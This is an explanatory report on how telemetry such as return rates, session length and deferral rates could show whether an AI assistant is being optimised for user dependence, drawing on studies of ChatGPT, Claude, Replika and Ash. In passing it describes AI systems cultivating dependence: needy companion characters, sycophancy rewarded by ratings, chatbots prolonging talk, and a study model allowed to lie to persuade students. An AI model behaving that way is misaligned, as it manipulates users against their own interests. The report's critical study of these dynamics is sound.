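# Product metrics that would show an AI assistant is being optimised for user dependence

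## Reliance, dependence and what companies can log

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, writes text and holds conversations in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are general-purpose assistants. Replika and Character.AI are companion apps, which people use mostly for company and role-play. The companies that make these products keep records of use, called telemetry, such as when someone opens the app, how many messages they send and whether they press the thumbs-up button. They consult telemetry when choosing which version of a product to release and, to some extent, when training the next model.

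People who cannot do without an assistant come back often and stay long, which makes its usage metrics look good. A company that optimises for those metrics could end up with an assistant that makes people depend on it, whether or not anyone intended that. But people also come back often to a tool that works, so a rise in daily visits could reflect either dependence or usefulness.

Reliance is regular use of an assistant, whether or not that is good for the user. An accountant who has it draft her client emails every morning relies on it. Dependence is reliance that has become compulsive, excludes other help, or weakens the user's own judgment or functioning. A man who cannot decide what to have for lunch without opening the app is dependent on it. Cultivated dependence is dependence that the product's design or training produces or deepens, and that the user would not endorse on reflection.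 The relationship-science review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that some companion apps have characters programmed to seem needy and to want daily visits. A user who keeps checking on such a character out of obligation, and wishes she didn't, is an example of cultivated dependence.

### Where reliance turns into dependence

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses "overreliance" for a single failure of judgment, such as a programmer accepting generated code that contains a security hole. It uses "overdependence" for the longer pattern in which a person substitutes the system for their own judgment and learning. Either can occur without the other. Someone can accept a wrong answer on their first day with an assistant, and someone else can spend years having an assistant that seldom errs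 do all their writing.

Reliance on an AI for comfort can't be judged by whether its answers are correct. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They define overreliance by the character of the reliance rather than its intensity, because an intensity threshold would require someone to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much. Reliance becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, for example when the user has trouble disengaging, puts the AI ahead of other people or hands it important judgments. The definition doesn't require visible harm, which they coded separately. They found signs of overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%.

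In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, used language models to screen and rate 1.5 million Claude conversations. Their instructions to the rating model list what is not evidence of dependency: long conversations, multiple sessions, questions across many parts of life, sharing vulnerable material, finding the assistant very helpful, and preferring it for certain tasks. Affection, such as calling the AI a friend, is rated on a separate attachment scale. The researchers told the model to focus above all on the question "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" If the user can function normally, the amount of use does not count.

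These approaches differ on what counts as dependence. The behaviours that Nguyen and colleagues coded most often were sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion. Sharma and colleagues would count neither as dependency by itself, and Nguyen and colleagues add that no single behaviour establishes clinical dependence. The boundary is unclear even within Sharma and colleagues' scheme. They describe a user with chronic anxiety who turns to the assistant three or four times a week, has a therapist and a supportive partner, and copes without the assistant, though with more difficulty. Their instructions rate this user as moderately dependent, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that normal functioning determines whether someone is dependent.

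Weakened judgment must be applied carefully as a criterion, since nearly every tool weakens some skill. Sharma and colleagues see no loss of empowerment when people gain GPS and lose the ability to navigate by the stars. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the slower mental arithmetic that comes with using a calculator matters little, because the skill is narrow, the device is highly reliable and errors usually do little harm. Language models, however, could weaken reasoning, writing and judgment together, and people need those abilities to notice when the model is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also argue that the models are not yet reliable enough to serve as the safety net a calculator provides. This argument about reliability weakens as models improve, but the concern about foundational abilities remains.

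Another test is whether the user would approve of the habit. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic accepts forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but Anthropic treats the case differently if that person has said they want to improve their own skills. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic compares this to a trusted friend, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

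The endorsement test can distinguish cases that the other criteria can't. A programmer who gets all her code from one assistant relies on it exclusively, but may be content with that after thinking it over. Logs don't record reflective endorsement, so a company would have to ask her, and her answer may depend on whether it asks at two in the morning or a month later. Long dependence may also change what a person is willing to endorse. The constitution describes what Anthropic wants from Claude, but it isn't evidence of how Claude's users fare.

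### Whether heavy use amounts to addiction

Some researchers go further and speak of addiction. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research led by Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, on addictive patterns of chatbot use that affect people's daily lives. The research suggests that chatbot design could be partly to blame. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose viewing intensive chatbot use within a behavioural addiction framework. Their viewpoint article draws on emerging clinical observations of vulnerable people.

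Others think the evidence does not yet support the label. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions the construct of "ChatGPT addiction". *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a newer review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues assessed twelve studies of robots and chatbots against strict definitions of attachment and problematic use. In attachment theory, a person with a true bond wants to stay close to the figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers on separation. Problematic use means losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite harm. The twelve studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct addiction.

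That finding is about missing evidence and doesn't show that dependence is rare. It is also fairly modest, because the reviewers' original search logs did not survive. They rebuilt their set of studies afterwards and describe it as non-exhaustive.

Both sides of the dispute rely on poor measurements. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers use "reliance", "dependence" and "addiction" interchangeably. One 2025 study treats AI dependency as a recognised form of behavioural addiction, while another from the same year says dependence generally does not reach that severity. Almost all of the 37 studies rely on surveys. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) questioned 290 chatbot users aged 18 to 25. Of these, 74 called themselves dependent, but they did not score as dependent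 on existing scales. The scales, many of which are built on clinical ideas of addiction, may miss an ordinary kind of dependence. Or young people may use the word to mean frequent, efficient delegation, which is close to how the participants defined it. But the participants also described fading abilities and lost confidence, so their use of the word probably isn't the whole explanation.

The clinical label matters little for product metrics. A user who no longer trusts himself to send a work email unchecked is dependent in the sense defined above, whatever a psychiatrist would call it. But because of the dispute over the label, companies do not yet have a trusted measure of dependence to check their telemetry against.

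### Three claims that need different evidence

To accuse a company of optimising an assistant for dependence is to make three claims at once:

1. Users are dependent.
2. The assistant's behaviour makes them so.
3. The development process selects for that behaviour, intended or not.

Evidence that users are dependent has to come from their lives, such as whether they can manage without the assistant, still go to other people, or have tried to cut down and failed. Usage counts are only indirect evidence of dependence.

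Showing that the assistant causes the dependence requires a comparison. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, in which case loneliness and heavy use will be correlated even if the chatbot affects neither. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 404 people that linked longer sessions to loneliness through problematic use. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which came first. The same review describes a trial that randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. Random assignment makes a causal answer possible because chance alone decides who gets which version.

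The claim about development concerns the company. "Selects" means roughly what it does in breeding. The developers try many versions and keep those that score well on some measure, which favours whatever raises the score. The evidence is in training and launch records, especially those showing which measures counted and which could stop a release. Statements of intent help a little. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states an intention to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That wording leaves room for time on site that is beneficial, and a chart of minutes per user can't show which kind has grown.

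A person can become dependent on an assistant that did nothing to encourage dependence. An assistant can also plead with users to stay without affecting them, while its developers unknowingly reward the pleading.

### What a company can record

Most of the evidence starts from seven kinds of record, each with a characteristic gap.

| Record | What it can contain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
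| Event times and counts | Start and end of each session, number of messages, days between visits | Why the person came back |
| Ratings | Thumbs-up, thumbs-down, scores | What the person thinks of the answer a month later |
| Edits and copies | Whether the user copies an answer, changes it or asks for another | Whether the user checked it somewhere else |
| Classifier labels | A program's judgment of a conversation's topic, mood or signs of attachment | Anything the user never typed |
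| Surveys | Users' own reports of mood, habits and other sources of help | What the people who didn't reply would have reported |
| Notifications | Which reminders the product sent, when, and who opened them | Whether the user would have come back unprompted |
| A/B test records | Which version each user received, the results, the decision that followed | Effects that appear after the test ends |

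A company can use these records to calculate the return rate, the share of users who come back within a stated period. It can only estimate the deferral rate, the share of answers that users accept without changing or checking, because the records show changes inside the product but not whether someone checked an answer elsewhere.

Labels from a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, look the most informative because they are based on what people wrote. Sharma and colleagues used a privacy-preserving tool called Clio. A smaller model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. That is a forgiving standard when there are only four levels, from none to severe, because a rating of "mild" passes even if the human chose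 "none". Privacy limits also confined the team to single conversations, whereas dependence usually develops over many. They also note that a user who acts on advice and later regrets it may never return to the conversation to mention it.

### How ratings and tests shape the next model

Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text from a very large collection of it, then commonly adjust it using human ratings. People rate or compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Its predictions serve as the reward signal, the score that the assistant is trained to increase. Developers now also train on synthetic data derived from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central part, as Sharma and colleagues explain. Some of this feedback comes from users of the product. OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) describes using thumbs-up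 and thumbs-down feedback on ChatGPT's responses to teach its models. Before launching a new version, the company can run an A/B test, which gives that version to randomly chosen users and the old one to others, and compares the results. It may also set a guardrail metric, a measure that can block the launch if it worsens, even when the main measure improves. The winning version goes to all users, and their ratings feed the next round of training.

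Nobody in that cycle has to want dependence. Most ratings capture a short-term reaction, and they can reward sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, which is how a ChatGPT update of April 2025 came to the point where OpenAI withdrew it within days, an episode that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts. A/B tests have a blind spot of their own. Suppose a new version changes the share of users who return within a week by Δ percentage points, and split that change into two parts:

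Δ = Δ_useful + Δ_dependent

Here Δ_useful is the change due to better or worse help, and Δ_dependent is the change due to users finding it harder to stay away. Random assignment lets the company estimate their sum, Δ, well, but not how much each part contributes. If the company launches whenever Δ is above zero, it will launch a version that is slightly less useful (Δ_useful = −1) and much harder to stay away from (Δ_dependent = +3), because the total is +2. A guardrail metric could prevent that launch if it tracks Δ_dependent separately, for instance through the share of users who report that they want to cut down and can't.

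## Return rate, session length and frequency of use

The weekly return rate in that example is one of several measures that companies compute from the same raw material, a log of who sent a message and when. Four are common:

- Day-N retention = users from a starting group who are active on day N ÷ all users in that group
- Daily over monthly active users = average number of users active per day ÷ users active at least once in the month
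- Sessions per user = sessions in a period ÷ users active in that period
- Turns per session = turns ÷ sessions, where a turn is one message from the user and the reply to it

Suppose five people sign up on the same day, day 0, and the company follows them for 30 days, counting the first.

| User | Active days | Back within days 1–7 | Active on day 7 | Sessions | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
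| Ana | 30 | yes | yes | 60 | 180 |
| Ben | 15 | yes | yes | 15 | 300 |
| Carla | 10 | yes | no | 10 | 30 |
| Dev | 4 | yes | no | 4 | 28 |
| Eva | 1 | no | no | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 4 | 2 | 90 | 540 |

Two of the five users were active on day 7, so day-7 retention is 40%. Four came back at some point in the first week, so a company that counts any return within seven days would report 80%. The five users had 60 active days in total over a 30-day month, which is an average of 2 daily users and a daily-to-monthly ratio of 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. They had 90 sessions and 540 turns, which is 18 sessions per user and 6 turns per session.

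The averages don't describe any individual user, since Ana accounts for two thirds of the sessions and Ben for more than half of the turns. Ana's row in the table would be the same whether she was a pharmacist who checks two dosages a day or someone who can't text her sister without asking the assistant first.

The numbers also depend on the rule for ending a session. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) counts a new session after more than 30 minutes of silence from the user. With a ten-minute cutoff, some of Ben's long evening sessions would split in two, and his turns per session would fall even though his behaviour hadn't changed.

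### Where turns per session came from

Developers of task-oriented chatbots could measure how often the bot completed its task. Microsoft's XiaoIce, a companion (or "social") chatbot released in China in May 2014, had no single task, so *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) defined success for such chatbots as turns per session. The paper contrasts personal assistants such as Siri, which aim to finish the task and end the conversation quickly, with social chatbots, which bring up new topics to keep it going. In one sample conversation, a user asks XiaoIce for the time, which it could have given in one turn. XiaoIce replies with something else, gives the time only later, and then asks whether the user is planning a trip.

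Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, reported an average of 23 turns per session, more than in conversations with other chatbots or between humans. Because a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation but make people less likely to return, they averaged turns over one to six months and also tracked the number of active users. They found that task skills such as booking tickets often shorten sessions at first, because users get what they want sooner. They included these skills anyway, arguing that efficient help builds trust and strengthens the emotional bond in the long run.

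Both safeguards protect the measure against a dull or useless product, but not against one that people use compulsively. Zhou and colleagues illustrate success with a user who tried XiaoIce's features in his first session, was talking to it almost every day after seven weeks, and two weeks later preferred it whenever he needed someone to talk to. He may have gained a comfort he had lacked, or he may have stopped calling his friends. Turns and active users go up in both cases. This ambiguity matters beyond XiaoIce because Chai, Meta and other companies have since trained or selected chatbots on signs that users will return.

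### Long sessions and frequent sessions

Session length and frequency of use don't always rise together, so a company can't rely on just one of them. Zo, the North American counterpart of XiaoIce, was a chatbot that Microsoft ran from 2016 to 2019 in the persona of a 21-year-old woman. Brinkman and Grudin studied the complete logs of 2,000 Zo users and found that the tenth with the most sessions had fewer exchanges in each, while the tenth with the longest sessions came back less often. Zo kept almost no memory between conversations, which may have disappointed people who had confided in it the day before.

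Part of this pattern could result from averaging. Someone who talks to Zo once, for 80 exchanges, has an average session length of 80 exchanges. That average is much harder to sustain over 50 sessions, so the users with the highest averages will tend to be people who came only a few times. Session length and frequency also often rose together when Brinkman and Grudin grouped users by motive. Users looking for friendship averaged 12.2 sessions of 22.8 exchanges, while those who came for games and other built-in skills averaged 3.3 sessions of 7.5 exchanges.

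Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, found that users of Pinterest, an app with a feed of recommended images, returned sooner after longer sessions. This held at all nine cutoffs they used to separate shorter from longer sessions, which ranged from 2 to 38 minutes. The median difference in return time was about 2.2 hours with a 5-minute cutoff and about 2.7 hours with a 20-minute cutoff.

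The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Brinkman and Grudin compared people, whereas Wang and colleagues compared sessions. A group of devoted users who always stay long and return quickly could produce the Pinterest result even if long sessions never made anyone return sooner. Both studies are observational, and a feed of pictures differs from a conversation, so a company would have to establish the relationship for its own product. Even then, it would know only how one kind of use predicts another, since the outcome in the Pinterest study was more use and nobody measured whether the returning users were better off.

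### Why people return to a product that serves them badly

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) start with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host sees the empty bowl and refills it, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. In their formal model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to visit a platform. During the visit, the impulsive self sometimes continues to the next item before the reflective self can decide to leave.

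The model has four quantities. Each item is worth v on average for as long as the user is still interested, and after each item there is a probability q that the interest continues. The impulsive self takes over with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". W is what the person could have gained elsewhere in the time that one item takes. The expected net benefit of a visit, S, and its expected length, T, are then:

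S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wanted. The second covers the part after the user has had enough but carries on, gaining nothing and losing W with every item. Kleinberg and colleagues had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but an item could also be one exchange with an assistant. Four versions of a product compare as follows when v = 3 and W = 1.

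| Version | q | p | Length T | Net benefit S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Harder to stop | 0.5 | 2/3 | 4 | 2 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

An A/B test that measured session length would show the same doubling for the second and third versions, even though one doubles the benefit to the user and the other halves it. In the fourth version, sessions are three times as long as in the original, but the user gets no net benefit from the visit. If the company raises p any further, the reflective self stops visiting and use drops from its peak to zero. This is how the model accounts for people who suddenly quit a platform they had used heavily.

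Drawn-out content can also lengthen sessions without adding benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish or hold interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of drawn-out content is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. An assistant that gives a recipe one step per message would have the same effect.

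Return rate is more informative than session length in this model, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching both, because if sessions get longer while fewer users visit at all, the product is probably moreish. But a user returns whenever S, the net benefit of a visit, is above zero, so the return rate can hold steady even as S falls from 8 to 2. Across many users with different alternatives, some would leave earlier, and the company would see a decline, though it might be small.

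Dependence creates two further problems that the model doesn't cover. First, Kleinberg and colleagues leave out habit formation, so their reflective self always controls the decision to open the app, whereas a compulsive user has lost that control. Second, the assistant may change W. Suppose someone using the third version gradually loses touch with the friends who used to help her, and W falls from 1 to 0.5. S then rises from 2 to 4. She has better reason than before to open the app because her alternatives have got worse. Each visit is sensible on its own, and a high return rate shows only that she keeps visiting.

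A low return rate is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that the assistant solved the user's problem. Someone whose boiler works again after one conversation may have no reason to come back for months.

Kleinberg and colleagues propose asking users how much time they had wanted to spend. In the third version, the user wanted two exchanges and had four, and the difference is a sign of moreishness that can't be seen in the log. They warn against minimising unwanted time alone, since a product that nobody uses would also have no unwanted time. The question is also less useful for someone who no longer has alternatives to the product, because she may want all the time she spends on it.

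### Heavy users of ChatGPT and Ash

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for signs of harm among heavy users. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by voice messages on at least one day. Their survey drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 from power users, and the two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did. The researchers also ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations. Emotional content was more common among power users, but most of them rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content.

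A product-wide average could easily miss such a small group. Because the group is so small, most heavy users also show few signs of emotional involvement.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the accompanying 28-day trial, which 981 of 2,539 recruits completed. Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day but could choose to talk for longer. Their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28.

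Participants who talked longer ended the month lonelier and socialising less, with higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. The emotional dependence scale measures distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, which is close to this report's definition of dependence. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time, the heaviest users showed clear declines in socialising and clear increases in dependence and problematic use.

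Participants chose how long they used ChatGPT, so the trial can't establish that the extra time caused the harm. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT more, but that correlation was very weak (r = −0.09), and the one between longer use and a decline in socialising was stronger (r = −0.217). Prior isolation therefore probably explains only part of the pattern. Events during the trial could explain more of it. For example, a break-up in the second week could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT, and adjusting for starting scores would not remove that effect. Heavy use is a reasonable guide to which users a company should ask about dependence, but the trial doesn't show that reducing their use would help them.

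The trial did randomise design, and design changed how long people used the chatbot. Participants given the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, about 40% more than the 4.35 minutes for text. At equal amounts of use, however, the engaging-voice group reported less emotional dependence than the text group. That comparison is hard to interpret because it holds usage constant even though the voice itself changed usage, so it doesn't show whether the additional minutes made anyone more dependent. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could account for both changes.

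*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support, for four weeks. On scales from 0 to 10, average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. Users also left home on slightly more days per week. People with more active days, more sessions or more minutes of use ended up with somewhat better scores, after accounting for their starting scores. The number of messages they sent did not predict any of these improvements.

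This is weaker evidence than the ChatGPT trial, and it points the other way. Each measure of use explained only about 1% of the remaining differences between people. There was no control group, so users who signed up at a low point may have recovered on their own. The sample includes only people who answered the week 4 questionnaire, which left out most of those who had given up on Ash by then. Two of the four authors work for the company that makes Ash, and the other two disclose payments or funding from it. Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that encouraging regular returns may do more good than encouraging long conversations. That advice would suit any company trying to increase use, and an uncontrolled study can't support it. They also didn't ask whether users could manage without Ash, and a person can sleep better while still needing the app to get through a bad evening.

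No number of daily minutes marks the start of dependence across products. The median participant in the Ash study logged 2,341 minutes in four weeks, or about 84 a day, which is three times as much as the heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial. Some of that may be idle time, since the researchers counted up to 120 minutes per session, and the participants used Ash more than a random sample of its users did. Even so, a daily limit that caught only the heaviest users in the ChatGPT trial would also catch at least half of the people in the Ash study, where average scores improved.

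### Breaking the return rate down

Return rate is probably most useful when it is split by whether the user's last task was solved. For example, two assistants might each solve half of their users' tasks and have half of their users return within a week. For the first, the return rate is 70% after a solved task and 30% after an unsolved one. For the second, these rates are reversed. The overall return rate is the same, but most of the second assistant's returning users come back after it failed to solve their task. A user who returns with the same question after a good answer may instead be looking for reassurance. Logs seldom record whether a task was solved, so the company has to infer it from a classifier, a follow-up question or a repeated request.

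A company should count returns that follow a notification separately, because a notification reaches users before they have decided to come back. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about videos embedded on other sites, which reach people who never decided to visit the platform. They argue that if much of the traffic for a type of content arrives this way, the content may be moreish. Some notifications are reminders that users set up themselves, such as for medication, so the company should also separate the notifications people requested from those it chose to send. Unprompted returns are better evidence that the person wanted to come, but they are not proof, because people can also check compulsively without being prompted.

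Night use is sometimes a reason to worry, because the assistant may be keeping someone awake. But Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that Ash may help most in the late hours, when distress peaks and other services are closed, and a night-shift nurse's usage log will look like an insomniac's. A change in one person's habits is therefore more informative than the hour of use. Wang and colleagues handled a related problem at Pinterest by comparing each user's activity with that user's own record over the previous two weeks, and by counting actions per item shown. After these adjustments, several signals that had seemed to predict lasting engagement, including clicks, became negative predictors, because they had mainly reflected how much people were browsing. An assistant company could likewise look for people whose conversations are moving later at night while their total use stays the same.

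Another metric is how often a user opens a session with no task in mind. Phang and colleagues found that, among participants in the ChatGPT trial who could talk about anything, casual conversation and small talk was the main category whose share grew as total use increased. Participants with the engaging voice also made more small talk. People who enjoy chatting will naturally chat for longer, so opening a session without a task is not in itself a sign of dependence. But new problems to solve can't explain why a user keeps returning without a task. If she does this more and more, unprompted and at hours when she used to be asleep, the company has good reason to ask her whether she wants to be using the assistant then.

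## Deferral rate: how often users accept the assistant's answer

Visit counts leave out what people do with the answers they get. One user may come twice a day and argue with half of what she reads, while another comes just as often and pastes everything straight into his work. The deferral rate should tell these two apart. A company has to infer acceptance from behaviour, and several kinds of behaviour could count:

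- accepting a suggested text or piece of code without editing it
- copying an answer word for word
- leaving the assistant's cited sources unopened
- approving an action that an agent proposes, where an agent is an assistant that carries out tasks itself, such as changing files or sending emails
- asking "what should I do?", which hands over the decision before there is any answer to accept

Users may edit an answer a little or a lot, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring edit distance, roughly the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, and how similar the two texts are in meaning. But a lawyer may copy a paragraph whole and then rewrite it in her word processor, where the assistant's maker can't see the changes. Unopened sources are a somewhat better clue that a user is deferring to the assistant. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*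 (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI followed its advice more often (r = 0.425), while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. Even so, a historian may leave a source unopened because she has already read it.

### Why the raw rate misleads

Accepting correct answers is sensible, so a good assistant should have a high deferral rate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common raw measures:

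- Agreement fraction = decisions that match the assistant's advice ÷ all decisions
- Switch fraction = decisions in which the user switched to the assistant's answer ÷ decisions in which the two first disagreed

The agreement fraction includes decisions that the user would have made anyway. The switch fraction leaves those out, but it treats a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two with a pair of measures, both of which require a record of what the user thought before seeing the advice:

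- Relative AI reliance = times the user switched from a wrong answer to the assistant's right one ÷ times the user was wrong at first and the assistant was right
- Relative self-reliance = times the user kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ times the user was right at first and the assistant was wrong

Suppose an accounting firm has offices in Leeds and York, and the staff in each office decide which of 100 expenses are tax-deductible. For each expense, they write down their own answer, see the assistant's, and then make a final decision. In both offices, the staff's first answers are correct for 65 expenses and the assistant's are correct for 80.

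| First answers | Decisions | Leeds accepts the assistant's answer | York accepts the assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and assistant both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Staff wrong, assistant right | 30 | 27 | 20 |
| Staff right, assistant wrong | 15 | 3 | 10 |
| Staff and assistant both wrong | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 85 |

Both offices accept 85 answers out of 100 and switch in 30 of their 45 disagreements, so the raw measures are the same for both. But York's staff give up a right answer for a wrong one ten times, and Leeds's staff three times. Relative AI reliance is 27 ÷ 30 = 90% in Leeds and 20 ÷ 30 = 67% in York. Relative self-reliance is 12 ÷ 15 = 80% in Leeds and 5 ÷ 15 = 33% in York. When York's staff disagree with the assistant, they give way two thirds of the time whether it is right or wrong.

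Leeds gets 89 decisions right, more than either the staff or the assistant would have alone. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the combined result beats both. York gets 75 right, which is more than the 65 its staff would have got unaided but fewer than the 80 it would have got by accepting every answer.

A low relative self-reliance score is worrying when the user could have caught the assistant's errors, but Schemmer and colleagues point out that some errors follow no pattern a person could spot. If all of the assistant's errors were like that, and it was right more often than the user, the user would do best to accept every answer, and relative self-reliance would be zero.

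People can also defer too little. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. When the AI gave no explanations, participants who were initially right kept their answer against wrong advice about 72% of the time (relative self-reliance), but those who were initially wrong switched to correct advice only about 30% of the time (relative AI reliance). A design change that raised deferral to good advice would have helped these people.

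### Finding out which answers were wrong

A company rarely knows which of its assistant's answers were wrong. It can find out in four ways, but each works only for some answers.

One method is to give volunteers questions with known answers and plant errors in some of the assistant's replies. Of the four methods, only this one easily records the user's own first answer, which Schemmer and colleagues' measures require. But volunteers who expect a test may check more carefully than they do at home, and writing down an answer first may make them think harder. Planting errors in the live product instead would be unacceptable, because somebody would act on them.

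Users' later corrections are very easy to collect. For example, a user comes back and writes that the train didn't run on Sundays, and the company marks the earlier answer as wrong. But this finds only the errors that users notice. People who never check anything will report few errors, and a company that relied on corrections would conclude that it was serving them especially well.

Code is easier to check, since a company can often run automatic tests on it, but tests miss some faults, including many security holes. Tests also make acceptance harder to interpret, because a programmer who accepts a suggestion unread and then runs her own tests has still checked it.

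Expert review of a random sample can cover medicine, law and other fields without automatic tests, but it gets more expensive as the assistant improves. If 3% of answers are wrong, 1,000 reviewed answers will include about 30 wrong ones. If users accepted 18 of those, the estimated rate of accepting wrong answers is 60%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. To narrow the margin to 5 points, experts would have to review more than 12,000 answers. A company could reduce the cost by reviewing more answers on topics where it expects errors, as long as it adjusts for that when calculating the overall rate.

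### How often people follow wrong answers

Experiments avoid the problem because the researchers decide which answers are wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are usually wrong. They call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In one experiment with 359 participants, people who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Across all three, participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*.

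Those rates overstate the damage, because many people would have got the puzzles wrong anyway. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports accuracy of about 46% without help, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and right advice raised it by about 25. The chatbot's overall effect would depend on how often it was wrong, and ordinary assistants are wrong much less often than the one in this kind of experiment.

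*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience when to trust an assistant. Students answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In one experiment with 420 participants, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been about 95% sure of on average.

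| Record in the first four conversations | Students told the right answer after each one | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% gave up their correct answer | 38% gave it up |
| Always wrong | 21% gave it up | 48% gave it up |

Students who never learned the right answers were about as willing to follow an assistant that had misled them four times as one that had been right four times, since the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one, yet they followed the two about equally often (89% and 90%). A company therefore can't replace behavioural measures with a survey about trust.

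Jones and colleagues instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so ordinary assistants probably talk fewer people out of correct answers. The finding about feedback is likely to apply more widely. Someone who asks about a diet or a career move may wait years to find out whether the advice was good, and may never be able to separate its effect from other causes. A user's long experience with an assistant is therefore weak evidence that their trust in it is justified.

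A company that adds explanations to its assistant's answers may see its deferral rate rise, and may even help its users, without making them any better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be chance. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from about 30% to 39% and left relative self-reliance roughly unchanged.

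### How people perform once the help is gone

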